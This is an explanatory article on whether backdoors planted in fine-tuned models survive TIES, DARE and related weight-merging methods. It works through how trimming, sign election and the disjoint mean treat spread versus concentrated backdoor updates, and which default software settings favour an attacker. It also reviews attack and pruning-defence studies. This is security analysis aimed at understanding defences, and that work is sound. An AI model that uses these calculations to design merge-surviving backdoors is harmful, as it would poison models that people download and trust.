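# Do backdoors survive TIES and DARE model merging?

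## What do TIES and DARE do to the models they merge, and how does a backdoor get in?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") and DARE ("drop and rescale") are two of the best-known merging methods. Both discard most of each model's learned changes before combining the rest. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. People who merge models from public websites may include a backdoored one without knowing it. Because TIES and DARE discard so many of the learned changes, they might also remove the backdoor.

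### Fine-tuning, task vectors and the reasons for merging

Merging of this kind starts from one pre-trained model, the base model: a network that some company or laboratory has already trained on a large body of general data. Fine-tuning means training that network a little further on a narrower set of examples, such as mathematics problems or medical questions. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model and the same number of weights, and most of those weights have moved only slightly. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a list of changes, one number per weight, which researchers call the task vector. With θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned model,

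τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Each position in this list corresponds to one weight and is called a coordinate. Adding τᵢ back to θ₀ restores the fine-tuned model exactly. A merging method adds several task vectors to θ₀, usually after altering them.

The main reason to merge models is to save compute. A merged model takes only as much compute to run as one of the models it combines, while an ensemble runs several models on every input and pools their outputs, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Separate teams can also build their models independently and combine them later, as Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) note in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*. Merging also needs no training data. This helps in fields like healthcare, where privacy rules may prevent the data from being shared even when the model trained on it is public, as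 Davari and Belilovsky (2023) point out in *Model Breadcrumbs*.

Companies use these methods when developing released models. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight language models for phones and laptops, with 350 million to 8.3 billion weights. Merging is the last of three stages that follow pre-training. Because merging takes little computing, Liquid AI ran several techniques in parallel, including TIES, DARE and a relative of DARE called DELLA, then scored the results and kept the best checkpoints. It does not name the technique that scored best. The models it merged presumably came from its own training runs, which makes this a fairly safe setting.

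Much other merging uses models made by strangers. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), who introduced DARE in *Language Models are Super Mario*, used it to build a model with 7 billion weights that ranked first on the public Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024. They did this without graphics processors or retraining. Free toolkits such as MergeKit let people use the same methods without knowing much about the algorithms.

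It may seem odd that adding weights works at all, and the shared base model is most of the explanation. Two networks trained from scratch can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so that averaging them mixes up unrelated parts. Models that start from the same base keep the same order. They also stay close together, and Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. For two trained models θ₁ and θ₂, the loss (the error that training minimises) of their average exceeds the average of their two losses by at most

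(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and the last factor is the squared distance between the models. Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter. A backdoored model that started from the same base and moved no further than its neighbours meets this condition as well as any honest one does.

### The backdoor and the attacker

An attacker can train a road-sign classifier to read stop signs correctly in ordinary photographs but answer "speed limit" whenever a trigger, such as a small yellow square, appears in the corner of the picture. For a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase in the prompt; *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the keyword "Magic" as an example. An owner who checks such a model on normal inputs will find nothing wrong, because those inputs do not contain the trigger.

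The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If an evaluator pastes the yellow square into 1,000 photographs of stop signs and the classifier answers "speed limit" on 930 of them, the attack success rate is 93%. A clean model may also misread a few of those pictures, so the rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Zhang and colleagues report the rate directly because, they say, their base model and their merges of benign models already strongly resist the attacks.

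In the usual threat model, which Zhang and colleagues also use, the attacker uploads one fine-tuned model and controls nothing afterwards. The attacker does not know the merging method, its settings, or how many and which benign models (the partner models) will go into the same merge. But the attacker can make the upload useful, which helps get it chosen because people pick models by how well they perform some task and seldom check where they came from. Zhang and colleagues cite a Japanese-language mathematics model built from community models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Its makers selected those models for their skill in Japanese and in mathematical reasoning.

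Once someone selects the attacker's uploaded model for a merge, the attacker's changes go into the merged model's weights without any further training on clean data. The simplest kind of merging has no other intermediate step either.

### Task Arithmetic, the merge without a filter

Task Arithmetic adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number λ, the merging coefficient, and adds the result to the base model:

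θₘ = θ₀ + λ · Σᵢ τᵢ

Here θₘ stands for the merged weights, and Σᵢ means a sum over all the models in the merge. Some versions give each model its own coefficient. When λ is one divided by the number of models, the formula is a plain average of the models. The sum includes every change in every task vector, including the backdoored model's. Merging only scales each change by λ and adds the other models' scaled changes at the same coordinate, which can strengthen or weaken it. Task Arithmetic is the usual comparison for TIES and DARE because it has no filter.

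Summing the weight changes from several fine-tuned models causes interference. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that contribute little to the task, and these accumulate as noise in the sum. Worse, if two models change the same weight in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel and both tasks suffer. TIES was designed to deal with both problems.

### TIES

TIES has three steps, and after the first it treats each coordinate separately. Here τᵢⱼ denotes the change that model i makes at coordinate j.

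1. Trimming keeps the largest k% of the changes in each task vector, judged by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero:
   τ̂ᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼ if |τᵢⱼ| is among the largest k% in τᵢ, and 0 otherwise.
2. Sign election adds up the trimmed changes at each coordinate and takes the sign of the total:
   γⱼ = sgn(Σᵢ τ̂ᵢⱼ).
3. The disjoint mean averages only the non-zero changes whose sign agrees with γⱼ. If Aⱼ is the set of models that agree and |Aⱼ| is their number,
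   mⱼ = (sum of τ̂ᵢⱼ over the models in Aⱼ) / |Aⱼ|.

The merged weight at coordinate j is then the base weight plus λ · mⱼ. By default, k is 20% and λ is 1.

Liquid AI calls the elected sign the "majority sign", which is slightly misleading. Its formula, like the one above, takes the sign of a sum, so a large change in one model can outweigh small opposite changes in two others. In the third step, TIES divides by the number of models that agree with the elected sign at that coordinate, which may be one, not by the number of models in the merge.

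In a toy example, three models, A, B and C, have five weights each, and trimming keeps the two largest changes in each task vector (k = 40%, because the example is so small). The changes are in ten-thousandths, and parentheses mark those that trimming sets to zero.

| Coordinate | A | B | C | Plain average | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −8 | −6 | +2.0 | +20 |
| 2 | (−3) | (+2) | +11 | +3.3 | +11 |
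| 3 | (+1) | (+1) | (−2) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +15 | (−1) | (+3) | +5.7 | +15 |
| 5 | (−2) | −14 | (−1) | −5.7 | −14 |

At the first coordinate, B and C both have negative changes, but these add up to −14 against A's +20. The elected sign is therefore plus, so TIES drops B's and C's changes and A's enters the merged model at full size. Plain averaging would shrink it to a tenth of its size. At each of coordinates 2, 4 and 5, only one model's change survives trimming, and it too enters at full size. TIES was designed to do this, so that a change that matters to one model doesn't shrink because the others contribute nothing there.

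The TIES paper bases its case for trimming on an experiment with single models. The experiment kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector and reset the other weights to their base values. The models still did their tasks about as well as before, so the other 80% of the changes were redundant for those tasks.

Researchers run TIES with different settings. When Yu and colleagues used it to merge language models of 13 billion weights, they chose among keeping 50%, 70% and 90% of the changes, all far more than the default keeps. Descriptions of how the trimming step ranks changes also differ. According to Davari and Belilovsky, TIES ranks all the changes in a model together, which tends to remove changes from the early layers. Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *DELLA-Merging*, describe it as ranking the changes within each layer, so that every layer keeps its share. A change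 near the input might therefore survive one version but not the other.

### DARE

DARE pays no attention to the size of a change. For each coordinate of each task vector it makes a random draw with a fixed drop rate p:

τ̃ᵢⱼ = 0 with probability p, and τᵢⱼ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

At a drop rate of 0.9, DARE sets nine in ten changes to zero and multiplies the rest by ten. A change of 0.001 therefore becomes either 0 or 0.010, but its average is still 0.001, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.010 = 0.001.

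Yu and colleagues carry the same reasoning over to what the network computes. A unit in a linear layer multiplies each input xⱼ by its weight and adds up the products. Fine-tuning alters that sum by

Δh = Σⱼ τⱼ · xⱼ

After dropping and rescaling, the expected change is Σⱼ (1 − p) · τⱼ / (1 − p) · xⱼ, which again equals Δh. This equality holds on average over many random draws, but a person merging models makes only one. A single draw works in practice because each unit sums over thousands of inputs, so the individual errors mostly cancel. Yu and colleagues call their proof "rough", and the experiments provide stronger support for the method.

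In those experiments, DARE could remove 90% of the changes from a range of fine-tuned language models with little loss of performance. Larger models tolerated higher drop rates. The 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath, a family of models fine-tuned for mathematics, still performed well with 99% of the changes removed, but the 7- and 13-billion versions failed at that rate. Rescaling was essential. With 90% of the changes dropped, the 7-billion version's internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original ones with rescaling (1 would mean the same direction), but only about 0.68 without it. In tests by Deep and colleagues at the same drop rate, their fine-tuned model scored 46.4 with rescaling and 0 without it.

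Rescaling works poorly with a filter that selects changes by size. Yu and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of the changes in models with 7 billion weights. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 46.70 when they left the remaining changes alone and 0.37 when they enlarged them. The remaining changes are already the largest, so enlarging them overshoots. This is a good reason for TIES to leave its trimmed task vectors at their original scale.

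The redundancy has limits. Most changes in the models that Yu and colleagues studied were smaller than 0.002. They then measured the changes in WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model, from Llama 2 instead of its true base, Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code-related text. These changes often exceeded 0.01, and dropping just 10% of them took the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.41 to zero. Dropping 10% of the weights themselves, instead of the changes, was nearly as destructive for other models. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities that the base model already has, and that a small fraction of the changes is enough to unlock them.

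For merging, the benefit of dropping is that the task vectors collide less often. If three models each lose 90% of their changes at random, a surviving change in one of them has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of meeting no survivor from the other two. After DARE has thinned out each task vector, any merging rule can combine them. With Task Arithmetic the result is

θₘ = θ₀ + λ · Σᵢ τ̃ᵢ

In the merges that Yu and colleagues tried, DARE's gains over plain Task Arithmetic were uneven. The HumanEval score for a merge of an instruction-following model with a programming model rose from 31.70 to 35.98. On other combinations and tests, DARE changed the score little or lowered it slightly.

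### Combinations and relatives

Liquid AI defines DARE with TIES (DARE-TIES) as a method that uses random dropping and rescaling instead of trimming, before the sign election and the disjoint mean. Yu and colleagues originally ran all of TIES, including trimming, after DARE, but most changes were already zero by then, so trimming mainly removed zeros.

DELLA makes the drop rate depend on size. It ranks the changes, gives the largest the lowest probability of being dropped and the smallest the highest, and divides each survivor by one minus its own drop probability. In the formula of Deep and colleagues, the change with rank rⱼ among n (0 for the largest) has the drop probability

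pⱼ = p − ε/2 + (ε/n) · rⱼ

where p is the average rate and ε sets the spread. Sign election and averaging follow as in TIES. With ε = 0 the dropping is DARE's, and if the only probabilities allowed are 0 for the largest changes and 1 for the others, it becomes the trimming step of TIES.

Model Breadcrumbs differs from all of these in its treatment of the largest changes. Within each layer, Davari and Belilovsky set both the smallest and the very largest changes to zero, on the view that extreme outliers disturb the other tasks, and then add up the remainder as in Task Arithmetic, with no sign election and no rescaling:

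θₘ = θ₀ + α · Σᵢ (mᵢ · τᵢ)

Here α is the merging coefficient, and the mask mᵢ is 1 at the coordinates that Model Breadcrumbs keeps and 0 at those with the largest and smallest changes. Model Breadcrumbs therefore always removes the largest change in a layer, which TIES always keeps when trimming.

### Designed to keep what fine-tuning taught

These filters were designed to fit several fine-tuned abilities into one set of weights, not to stop an attacker, and their designers judged them by whether each model could still do what its fine-tuning had taught it. The evidence that 80% or 90% of the changes are dispensable comes from the same test, since the learned behaviour remained after those changes were removed. A backdoor is also learned behaviour, which the attacker teaches through fine-tuning, often in the same run as the useful task, so it ends up in the same task vector. The filters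 select changes by size, sign or random draw, without using the model's inputs or outputs, so they cannot distinguish a change that helps to solve equations from one that responds to a yellow square.

Results from large models give further reason to doubt that the filtering in TIES and DARE stops backdoors. Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merges of up to eight fine-tuned models each, using versions of Google's PaLM-2 language model with 1 billion to 64 billion weights. They compared plain averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES, and found that the four methods performed very similarly at the larger sizes. They tested only ordinary tasks, but if filtering hardly changes which ordinary abilities survive a merge, we would need a specific reason to expect it to stop a backdoor.

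A backdoor may be simpler than the task it hides behind, and it could rest on changes too small to survive trimming. The partner models were never trained on the trigger, so there is no reason to expect them to change the same weights in the same direction. Measured attack success rates also vary widely with the attack. Whether a backdoor survives then depends on how large its changes are compared with the rest of the task vector, and on how the partner models change the same weights.

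## Does trimming away the small weight changes remove a backdoor?

At its default setting, TIES trimming deletes 80% of the changes in a task vector, which sounds like enough to break a backdoor. Often it isn't, because trimming ranks the backdoor's changes and the useful changes together. Suppose that fine-tuning on clean data alone would change the weight at coordinate j by uⱼ, and that training the backdoor shifts it by a further bⱼ. The list of these shifts is the backdoor vector, which is the backdoored model's weights minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The uploaded task vector contains only the sums:

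τⱼ = uⱼ + bⱼ

If t is the size of the smallest change that trimming keeps, the backdoor's change at coordinate j survives whenever

|uⱼ + bⱼ| ≥ t

Suppose the trimming threshold t is 10, in units of 0.0001. A backdoor change of +1 survives if the useful change to the same weight is +15, because the sum is 16, but not if the useful change is +3. A backdoor change of +12 survives for most weights, but not where the useful change is −5, because the sum is only 7. So a backdoor change can survive trimming if it is large or if the useful change to the same weight is large.

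### A spread backdoor and a concentrated one

For example, suppose a task vector has 10,000 coordinates, and the useful changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of each other and of the backdoor. If trimming keeps the top 20%, t is 1.28, because a normal variable lies more than 1.28 standard deviations from its mean 20% of the time.

Two backdoor updates can have the same Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) but distribute their changes differently. The spread update adds 0.1 at each of the 10,000 coordinates, so its norm is √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. The concentrated update adds 2 at just 25 coordinates, so its norm is also √(25 × 2²) = 10. An update's effect here is the total shift it causes in its own direction, summed over the coordinates. Before trimming, that is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 for the spread update and 25 × 2 =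 50 for the concentrated one. We compare the share of its own total that each update keeps after trimming.

For the spread update, the obvious guess is 20%, since only a fifth of the coordinates survive. But adding 0.1 everywhere also alters which coordinates survive:

- About 1,835 coordinates survive with or without the backdoor. Each retains its extra 0.1, which makes about 183.
- About 187 useful changes lie just below +1.28, and the extra 0.1 lifts them over the threshold. About 165 lie just beyond −1.28, and the extra 0.1 pulls them inside it, so trimming deletes them. Each of these 352 crossings moves the total by about 1.3 in the backdoor's direction, which makes about 468.

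Together that is about 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. The general formula comes from the expected value of a trimmed change when the backdoor adds b:

g(b) = ∫ x · φ(x − b) dx, taken over |x| > t

where φ is the standard normal density. Before trimming, the expected change is simply b, so for small b the share that survives is the slope of g at b = 0. Because φ′(x) = −x · φ(x), that slope is

E[z²; |z| > t] = 0.20 + 2t · φ(t) = 0.20 + 2 × 1.28 × 0.1755 ≈ 0.65

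The left-hand side is the average of z², with z² counted as zero whenever |z| is below t. It is also the share of the useful changes' sum of squares that survives trimming. Under these assumptions, trimming therefore removes no larger a share of a thinly spread backdoor than of the useful task, and TIES relies on the useful task still working afterwards.

The concentrated update does better still. At each of its 25 coordinates the sum follows a normal distribution centred on 2, which exceeds the threshold about 76% of the time, so about 19 of the 25 survive. The surviving share of the effect is

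E[z + 2; |z + 2| > 1.28] / 2 ≈ 1.835 / 2 ≈ 0.92

This is higher than 76% because the deleted coordinates are mostly those where the useful change had already cancelled much of the backdoor's.

The same formulas give the shares for other trimming levels:

| Share of changes kept | Spread update's effect retained | Concentrated update's effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 99% |
| 20% | 65% | 92% |
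| 10% | 44% | 83% |
| 5% | 28% | 72% |

A plain average of four models multiplies every weight change by 0.25, which weakens either update far more than trimming at the default level does. These percentages don't translate directly into attack success rates. A classifier's answer flips once the backdoor's effect outweighs the ordinary evidence in the picture, so a backdoor that keeps 65% of its effect may work every time or not at all.

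### How real task vectors differ from the example

Real weight changes do not follow a single normal distribution. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) reports a sparsity of about 0.32 to 0.33 for the task vectors of image classifiers, on a scale where 0 means that all changes have the same size and 1 means that only one is non-zero. Normally distributed changes would score about 0.20. A Laplace distribution, which has more tiny values and more very large ones, scores 0.29. Concentration has a larger advantage if the useful changes in the example follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation. Trimming to the top 20% then keeps about 52% of the spread update's effect and 96% of the concentrated one's.

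Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that the sizes of the weight changes also differ considerably across layers, module types and tasks. If TIES ranks all the changes together, the same backdoor change could therefore survive in one layer and disappear in another. Luo and colleagues instead trim each weight matrix separately, keeping a larger share where the changes are similar in size. The share they keep is the median size divided by the 95th percentile. For normally distributed changes, this is 34%, which would leave about 83% of a spread backdoor's effect, so the method that improves results on useful tasks also preserves more of a spread backdoor.

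Trimming may delete almost none of the noticeable changes if training altered few weights. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined seven language models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Between 47% and 86% of the weights in these models had moved by less than 0.00001. In the model with the highest share, only about 14% of the weights had changed noticeably, so keeping the largest 20% of changes would keep all of those, including any that served a backdoor. In another model, with 77% of weights nearly unchanged, the same cut would remove about an eighth of the noticeable changes. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning had changed a much larger share of the weights in most of the models the paper covers, so trimming has more to delete there.

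### Does keeping fewer changes lower the attack success rate?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of trimming. *BadMerging* (2024), which presents an attack on merged image classifiers, includes ablations (tests that vary one thing at a time) of the number and combination of tasks, the architecture and the merging algorithm. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), which presents an attack on merged language models, includes ablations of the malicious model's share of the merge and the strength of its backdoor vector.

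*TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) varied the fraction of weight changes kept, but measured only useful performance. As the fraction rose in steps of ten percentage points, the merged model's score fell and then levelled off. In a separate test on single models, reversing the signs of the smallest 70% or 80% of the changes made little difference, while reversing the largest 20% or 30% ruined performance. These results don't show whether the small changes matter to a backdoor. That would be easy to test by trimming one backdoored model at several levels, without merging, and measuring the attack success rate each time.

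The closest existing evidence is a comparison of TIES with Task Arithmetic, which has no trimming. Zhang and colleagues merged four fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-3-8B, one of them backdoored. When they planted the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 0% after both kinds of merge, so the backdoor failed even without trimming. With LoBAM, an earlier attack designed for merging, the success rate on prompts from the attacker's own task was 13% under Task Arithmetic and 26% under TIES. On prompts from other tasks, it was 38.7% under Task Arithmetic and 69.7% under TIES.

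The rise is the opposite of what a protective filter should produce, but it doesn't show that trimming alone was responsible. TIES also elects signs and averages differently, and Zhang and colleagues used each method's suggested settings, so the merging coefficients may differ too. Trimming could plausibly contribute, though, because it also removes changes from the partner models. If each of three partners keeps 20% of its changes at independent positions, there is a 0.8³, or 51%, chance that none of them keeps a change at the same position as a surviving backdoor change. Without validation data, Yadav, Tam and colleagues use a merging coefficient of 1 for TIES and 0.4 for Task Arithmetic. TIES doesn't shrink a lone change by averaging, so with these coefficients the change ends up two and a half times as large as under Task Arithmetic.

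Backdoors in image classifiers have also survived the full TIES procedure. In one experiment in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), two of the six merged models carried backdoors, and attack success on those two models' tasks still averaged 94% after a TIES merge.

### Pruning as a deliberate defence

Deleting parts of a network to remove a backdoor is an older idea than TIES. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried it in *Fine-Pruning* on three backdoored networks. One recognised faces, with sunglasses as the trigger. Another recognised spoken digits, with a noise pattern as the trigger. The third detected traffic signs and misread any sign with a sticky note on it. In the face and speech networks, triggered inputs activated neurons (the network's internal units) that stayed almost idle on clean inputs. Earlier researchers had seen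 the same in the traffic-sign attack.

This suggested a simple defence. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron is, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall. Liu and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer of each network. When they stopped, clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, and attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Attack success dropped suddenly, and only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

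They then built an attack against their own defence by training the network so that the backdoor and the useful behaviour relied on the same neurons. When they pruned the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. They responded with fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. The fine-tuning can alter the shared neurons because clean inputs activate them. Against both versions of the attack, fine-pruning cut the success rate to 0% for faces and to 2% or less for speech, but only to 29% and 37% for traffic signs.

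The good results for fine-pruning do not support TIES, because fine-pruning ranks neurons by how active they are on clean inputs, whereas TIES ranks weight changes by size and runs no inputs. A neuron that is idle on clean inputs may play its part in the backdoor through large weight changes, which TIES would keep. TIES also does no fine-tuning after the merge. Fine-pruning's failure does apply to TIES, since a backdoor that shares its neurons with useful behaviour survives pruning for much the same reason that a small backdoor change survives trimming when it is added to a large useful one.

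Later defences also relied on pruning but used different criteria to choose what to remove. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* builds on the finding that backdoored networks are unusually sensitive to deliberate disturbances of their neurons, which tend to make them give the attacker's answer even on clean inputs. For language models, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to delete (attention heads are the components that relate words in a text to each other). A gradient-based choice worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while methods based on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian uncertainty did better when it was a style of writing. If criteria that use the model's behaviour work unevenly across triggers, there is little reason to expect the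 size of the weight changes alone to work across all of them.

### When deletion switches a backdoor on

Pruning can also activate a backdoor. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied a common pruning method that speeds up networks by keeping the two largest of every four weights and setting the others to zero. They trained ten image classifiers that behaved normally before pruning, with an average attack success of about 4%. After pruning, it was above 99%, because the deleted weights had been suppressing the backdoor. Attack success stayed above 99% even after the pruned networks were fine-tuned on clean data, in contrast to the results from 2018.

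Guo and colleagues pruned the weights themselves, which sets them to zero, while TIES trims the changes, which returns weights to their base values. A merge then adds changes from partner models that the attacker can't predict. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the same effect with TIES. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that keeping fewer of a model's changes always weakens its backdoor. A clean test result on the uploaded model also doesn't guarantee that the trimmed version will be clean, so Guo and colleagues advise checking for backdoors both before and after compression.

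### Cutting the largest changes too

Concentrating a backdoor in a few very large weight changes protects it from TIES but not from Model Breadcrumbs, which removes the largest changes as well as the smallest. In their main experiments on image classifiers, Davari and Belilovsky deleted the smallest 85% to 90% of the changes in each layer and about the largest 1%.

If the 10,000 coordinates of the worked example form one layer, and Model Breadcrumbs deletes the smallest 90% and largest 1% of changes, it keeps only those between 1.64 and 2.58 in size. Deleting the smallest 90% alone would leave the concentrated update with 83% of its effect and the spread update with 44%. Deleting the largest 1% as well reduces these to 37% and 35%, so concentration gives almost no advantage. A more concentrated backdoor, with a change of 5 at each of four coordinates, also has a Euclidean norm of 10. TIES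 would keep almost all of its effect, while Model Breadcrumbs would keep less than 1%.

Cutting too much makes the merged model worse at its useful tasks. Across the settings that Davari and Belilovsky searched, the best cut at the top stayed around 1%. They also found that cutting both ends gave better merged models than cutting either end alone, so removing this much does not hurt the useful tasks. But it works only against backdoors that depend on outliers. In the example, the cut at the top removes only a fifth of the spread update's remaining effect. Zhang and colleagues trained their attack to withstand interference from unknown partner models, and an attack like that need not rely on a handful of very large changes either.

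## Can the benign models outvote a backdoor in the sign election?

After the sign election, TIES drops a backdoor change that survived trimming if the partner models' changes to the same weight have the opposite sign and a larger total magnitude. Partner models that never saw the trigger could in principle remove a backdoor this way, one weight at a time. With only a few partners and the default settings, they probably won't remove much of it, because most of the attacker's surviving changes have no opposing changes at the same weight, and a large change can exceed those that do oppose it.

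### Size decides the vote

Yadav, Tam and Choshen's slides on TIES, *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, describe merging as a vote on each weight, in which models may disagree or abstain. After trimming, a model abstains wherever its change is zero. Every other vote counts in proportion to the size of the change, so a change of 0.010 counts ten times as much as one of 0.001.

Suppose the attacker's model changes a weight by +0.010, and the three partners change it by −0.004, −0.003 and 0. The sum is +0.003, so the positive sign wins. The disjoint mean then averages only the positive changes, and the attacker's is the only one, so it enters the merged model at full size. Plain averaging would divide the sum by four and leave +0.00075. If each model had one vote regardless of the size of its change, the negative sign would win two to one and TIES would discard the attacker's change.

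| Merging rule | Elected sign | Change to the merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | +0.00075 |
| TIES, vote by size, λ = 1 | plus | +0.010 |
| TIES, vote by count, λ = 1 | minus | −0.0035 |

TIES doesn't put the models on a common scale before the vote. A model that has moved twice as far from the base model as another at every weight therefore has twice the influence on the vote at every weight. This can happen without malice, for example through longer training.

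The sign election also uses the attacker's total change to each weight, which combines the backdoor's shift with useful fine-tuning. Suppose useful fine-tuning moves a weight by +0.012 and the backdoor shifts it by −0.003. The total change is +0.009, so benign models with positive changes help the positive sign win, and the backdoor's negative shift enters the merge as part of that total.

### Which vote does merging software use?

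PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, offers both a vote by size and a vote by count. According to the company's blog post *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the "total" option adds up the changes, while "frequency" adds up only their signs. The library's reference page, *Model merge*, lists "total" as the default for both TIES and DARE-TIES. The worked example in the user guide, *Model merging*, doesn't set the option, so anyone who copies it gets the vote by size.

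PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep-learning framework, has a merging script with the same choice, called "sum" or "count", and "sum" is the default. An older README for Arcee AI's MergeKit lists three settings for TIES: the weight of each model, whether to normalise those weights, and the share of changes to keep. None of them selects the kind of vote. The newer README describes TIES as using "sign consensus" and doesn't mention a choice of vote either.

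Voting by count might not make the merged model any less useful. Hugging Face found that "frequency" often gave better results than "total" with TIES when it tried out combinations of adapters, including ones for image styles. Those experiments did not test backdoors, and no study seems to have compared attack success rates under the two kinds of vote.

A vote by count produces many ties, because one model against one is a tie. Hugging Face's PEFT code resolves ties in favour of the positive sign, so a positive backdoor change beats a single opposing change of any size, and a negative one loses. This rule is arbitrary, but over many weights the backdoor should win about half of these ties.

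PEFT also applies these votes to LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter consists of two small matrices, A and B, whose product BA is the change to a larger weight matrix. PEFT's basic TIES option trims A and B and votes on their entries. But (−B)(−A) equals BA, so two adapters with the same effect can count as opposite votes. The `ties_svd` option multiplies the matrices first and votes on the actual weight changes, which takes more memory. The calculations below apply to that kind of vote and to merges of fully fine-tuned models.

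### How often does a backdoor change meet an opponent?

An opponent at a given weight is a partner model whose change there survived trimming and has the opposite sign to the attacker's. Suppose each model keeps 20% of its changes, at independent positions and with random signs. Wherever the attacker's change survived, each partner then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of being an opponent. With three partners, the chance of no opponents is 0.9³, or 73%, compared with the 51% chance, worked out earlier, that no partner kept a change there.

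If all surviving changes have the same size, voting by size gives the same result as voting by count, and a single opposing change only ties with the attacker's change instead of outvoting it. The table counts half of the ties as losses.

| Number of partners | No other change at that weight | No opposing change | Attacker outvoted, all changes equal in size | Attacker outvoted, its change twice as large |
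|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 12% | 1% |
| 9 | 13% | 39% | 23% | 8% |

With three partners, a vote by count would therefore remove only about one in eight of the attacker's surviving changes. Counting votes instead of weighting them by size helps most when the attacker's changes are unusually large, because it raises the share removed from about 1% to 12%.

Trimming is partly why benign models can fail to outvote a backdoor, because it also removes changes that oppose the backdoor's sign. Hugging Face suggests keeping 50% of the changes as a starting point for adapters. At that level, each benign model has a 0.25 chance of opposing the backdoor at a given parameter, and the chance that none of three benign models does so falls from 73% to 42%. However, the additional opposing changes are the smaller ones that stricter trimming would have removed, so they have little influence when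 votes are weighted by size, though each still gets a full vote when votes are simply counted.

### Where the assumptions fail

Surviving changes are not scattered independently. Luo and colleagues found that the sizes of weight changes differ considerably across layers and module types, so if TIES ranks all of a model's changes together, several models may keep most of theirs in the same layers. Suppose every model keeps 36% of its changes in one half of the network and 4% in the other, which still averages 20%. The denser half then holds nine-tenths of the attacker's surviving changes. With three partners, the share of those surviving changes with no opposing change at the same position falls from 73% to 59%, and the share with no other change there at all falls from 51% to 32%. Clustering makes the vote more effective, but most of the attacker's surviving changes are still unopposed.

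Two models fine-tuned on the same task will probably move many of the same weights in the same direction. Their signs would then conflict less often than in the calculation, which treats signs as random, though they may still conflict with the signs of a backdoor's weight changes.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues measured how often the signs conflict after trimming. They found conflicts even between two models fine-tuned on different tasks, and also among models fine-tuned on the same task. The share of weights with a conflict rose as they merged more models. The independence assumption predicts such a rise. A conflict needs at least one positive and one negative change, so among N models that each keep 20% its probability is

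1 − 2 × 0.9ᴺ + 0.8ᴺ

This gives conflict rates of 2% for two models, 10% for four and 41% for ten. These rates understate how often a backdoor's changes meet a conflict, because they also count the many weights where the attacker's model has no surviving change. With four models, conflicts affect 10% of all weights but 27% of those where the attacker's change survived trimming.

### The disjoint mean can undo the dilution

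In a plain average of ten models, a weight change that only the attacker made shrinks to a tenth of its size. Under the disjoint mean, it stays at full size no matter how many other models are merged, unless some of them also keep a change to that weight.

The average effect is easy to work out if the attacker's surviving changes are about as large as everyone else's. At each weight, the disjoint mean gives some models a share and the others nothing, and the shares add up to one. If k partners have a surviving change at the same weight as the attacker, each of the k + 1 models gets a share of 1/(k + 1) on average. Averaging this over the possible values of k, with N models in total and 20% of changes kept, gives

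(1 − 0.8ᴺ) / (0.2 × N)

With four models, the disjoint mean preserves 74% of the backdoor's change, compared with 25% under plain averaging. With ten models, it preserves 45%, compared with 10%. As the number of models grows, the ratio between these percentages approaches five, which is one divided by the share of changes that trimming keeps (20%). Stricter trimming therefore lets the disjoint mean undo more of the dilution.

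These figures cover only changes that have already survived trimming. In the earlier example with normally distributed changes, trimming kept 65% of the effect of a backdoor spread thinly over all weights and 92% of the effect of one concentrated in a few. Multiplying by the average share from the disjoint mean gives a rough total for TIES, with a merging coefficient of 1:

| Number of models | Plain average | Task Arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | TIES, spread backdoor | TIES, concentrated backdoor |
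|---|---|---|---|---|
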